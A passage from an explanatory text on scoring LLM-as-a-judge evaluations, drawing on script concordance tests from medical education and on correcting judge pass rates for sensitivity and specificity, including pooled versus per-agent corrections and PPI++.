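Medical schools have a different way to score answers when experts disagree. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe a test of clinical reasoning in ambiguous situations. A question presents a patient and a possible diagnosis, then adds a new finding. The student rates how the finding changes the case for the diagnosis, usually from −2 (much weaker) to +2 (much stronger), and the score depends on how a panel of experts answered. In the common version, the credit for an answer is the number of experts who chose it, divided by the number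 who chose the most popular answer:

$$\text{credit}(a) = \frac{n_a}{\max_b n_b}$$

If six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, a judge gets 1 point for answering +1, 0.5 for +2 and about 0.17 for 0. It gets no points for a negative answer.

A judge could earn credit in the same way. For the ticket change, 70% of people picked "unacceptable" and 30% picked "acceptable" when forced to choose, so a verdict of "acceptable" would earn 0.43 instead of 0. This improves on the majority label, but the experts still make forced choices, so the credit measures how popular an answer is rather than how many experts would accept it. If all ten experts find two answers reasonable and nine prefer the same one, the other earns only a ninth of a point.

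The formula can also be too generous. If five experts on a panel choose +1 and four choose −1, a student who chooses −1 gets 0.8 points despite disagreeing with most of the panel. This is sensible if both readings of the evidence are sound, but not if the four experts misread the question, and it's impossible to tell which happened from the scores alone. Lineberry and colleagues criticised the validity of these tests in 2013. According to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* (2019), a review of examinations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, they found that the five-point scale can lead to misunderstandings and wrong assessments by the panel, and recommended three points instead. A three-point scale would remove disputes over the difference between +1 and +2, but experts could still disagree over whether to choose plus or minus.

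Partial credit may also reward playing safe. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) found that random guessing on three published tests scored two standard deviations below real examinees. But always choosing the middle answer can score better than guessing. Suppose that on one question five experts choose +1, four choose 0 and one chooses +2, and on the next five choose −1, four choose 0 and one chooses −2. Someone who answers 0 both times earns 0.8 on each question without reading either. A judge that rates everything as borderline could score well on a test of judges in the same way.

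Experienced doctors score higher than medical students on script concordance tests, but not by much. In Wan, Tor and Hudson (2019), *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 experienced general practitioners averaged 70.4 and 105 medical students averaged 64.9. Given the spread of scores in each group, and assuming the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen practitioner would outscore a randomly chosen student about three times in four. Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016) also point out in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* that there are several rival scoring methods, which reflect different views of what the test measures.

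One check from this field would also work well for model judges. In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (2020), Wan and colleagues asked students to explain each answer in writing, then compared the explanations with the panel's reasoning, which let them calculate how many of the credited answers came from sound reasoning. A judge that calls the ticket change acceptable because "the customer said yes" has misread the conversation, even if many raters chose the same verdict. A model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict, but it can still reveal factual mistakes.

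### Correcting a pass rate

Once the designer has settled which verdicts count as correct, people's labels can also be used to correct the judge's results. The correction needs two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of acceptable actions that the judge accepts (called recall above), and *specificity* is the share of unacceptable actions that it rejects. The judge's pass rate combines correct and false acceptances:

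$$\text{observed} = \text{true}\times\text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{true})\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting a model judge's pass rate for its sensitivity and specificity. In their main example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 30% of an agent's actions are acceptable, this judge passes 48% of them, and the correction formula converts 48% back to 30%. Without the correction, the pass rate is too high for any agent with fewer than 75% acceptable actions and too low for any agent with more.

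The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one because people must estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labelled cases. If the true rate is 50% and people have labelled 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable actions, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Having the judge grade more actions doesn't reduce it further. Labelling 200 random actions and ignoring the judge would give about seven points. At a true rate of 50%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity improves on the labels alone only if both are above roughly 85%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, met their condition for such an improvement. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

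The formula is also valid only if the human labels are correct. Lee and colleagues assume that raters don't disagree or that an agreed procedure settles their disagreements, but the choice of procedure can change the corrected pass rate. Suppose that of 100 actions, 50 are clearly acceptable, 30 are clearly unacceptable, and 20 could reasonably get either verdict. The judge accepts the first 50 and the 20 debatable ones, so its pass rate is 70%. If the raters also accept the debatable actions, the judge matches every label and the rate stays at 70%. If they reject them when forced to choose, the judge's specificity is $30/50 = 0.6$, and the formula lowers the rate to 50%, even though the judge's verdicts are the same.

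### One correction for two agents

Developers often want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every agent, because human labels are expensive. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the agents succeed at different rates, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether an action is acceptable. But a judge may also respond to length, style or familiarity, so it can miss more of one agent's acceptable actions than another's.

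Suppose two agents each choose an acceptable action 70% of the time, one using conventional methods and the other unusual ones. The judge's specificity is 0.9 for both agents, but its sensitivity is 0.9 for the agent using conventional methods and 0.6 for the other. The developer pools the labels and uses the average sensitivity, 0.75.

| | Conventional agent | Unusual agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
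| True validity rate | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Judge's pass rate | 66% | 45% | 21 points |
| Corrected with the pooled sensitivity | 86% | 54% | 32 points |
| Corrected with each agent's own sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The pooled correction makes the comparison worse. When two agents share a correction, the formula adds the same amount to both pass rates and divides both by the same number, so the gap between them becomes

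$$\frac{\text{observed}_1 - \text{observed}_2}{J}, \qquad J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

$J$, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Here it is 0.65, so the correction turns 21 points into 32. When $J$ is positive, applying the same correction to two agents keeps their order, so if the judge has ranked them wrongly, the correction only widens the gap between them.

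In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this with real models. He compared the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
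| Formula, shared correction | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Formula, separate corrections | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was slightly better, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma were little better than guesses. Separate corrections avoided the false confidence, but with such a poor judge the interval ran from −64 to +53, too wide to show which model was better.

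PPI++ is a different correction that starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{rate in the labels} + \lambda\,(\text{pass rate on all cases} - \text{pass rate on labelled cases})$$

The weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate then depends mostly on human verdicts. In biology, this estimate got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval (6 to 24 points) still missed the true value. These results cover only small models and two subjects, and Fiedler reports more mixed results in others. But the judge's errors differed between models even though each question had a single right answer. A judge has more opportunities to treat agents differently when they choose among many acceptable actions.

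Fiedler recommends that developers report sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each model, along with the difference in $J$ and its margin of error. If the judge is poor or the difference is large, they should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a more favourable formula. A shared correction can mislead even when the difference is small. In maths, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when the models were almost tied.

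Large differences in the judge's sensitivity between agents can be found with few labels. If people labelled 70 actions from each agent in the invented example, about 50 of each agent's would be acceptable, enough to tell a sensitivity of 0.9 from one of 0.6. Telling 0.9 from 0.85 reliably would take nearly 1,000 labelled actions per agent. If that smaller difference went undetected, it would create a false gap of 4.5 points between two equally good agents. But with nearly 1,000 labels per agent, a developer could estimate each agent's validity rate to within three points without using the judge.
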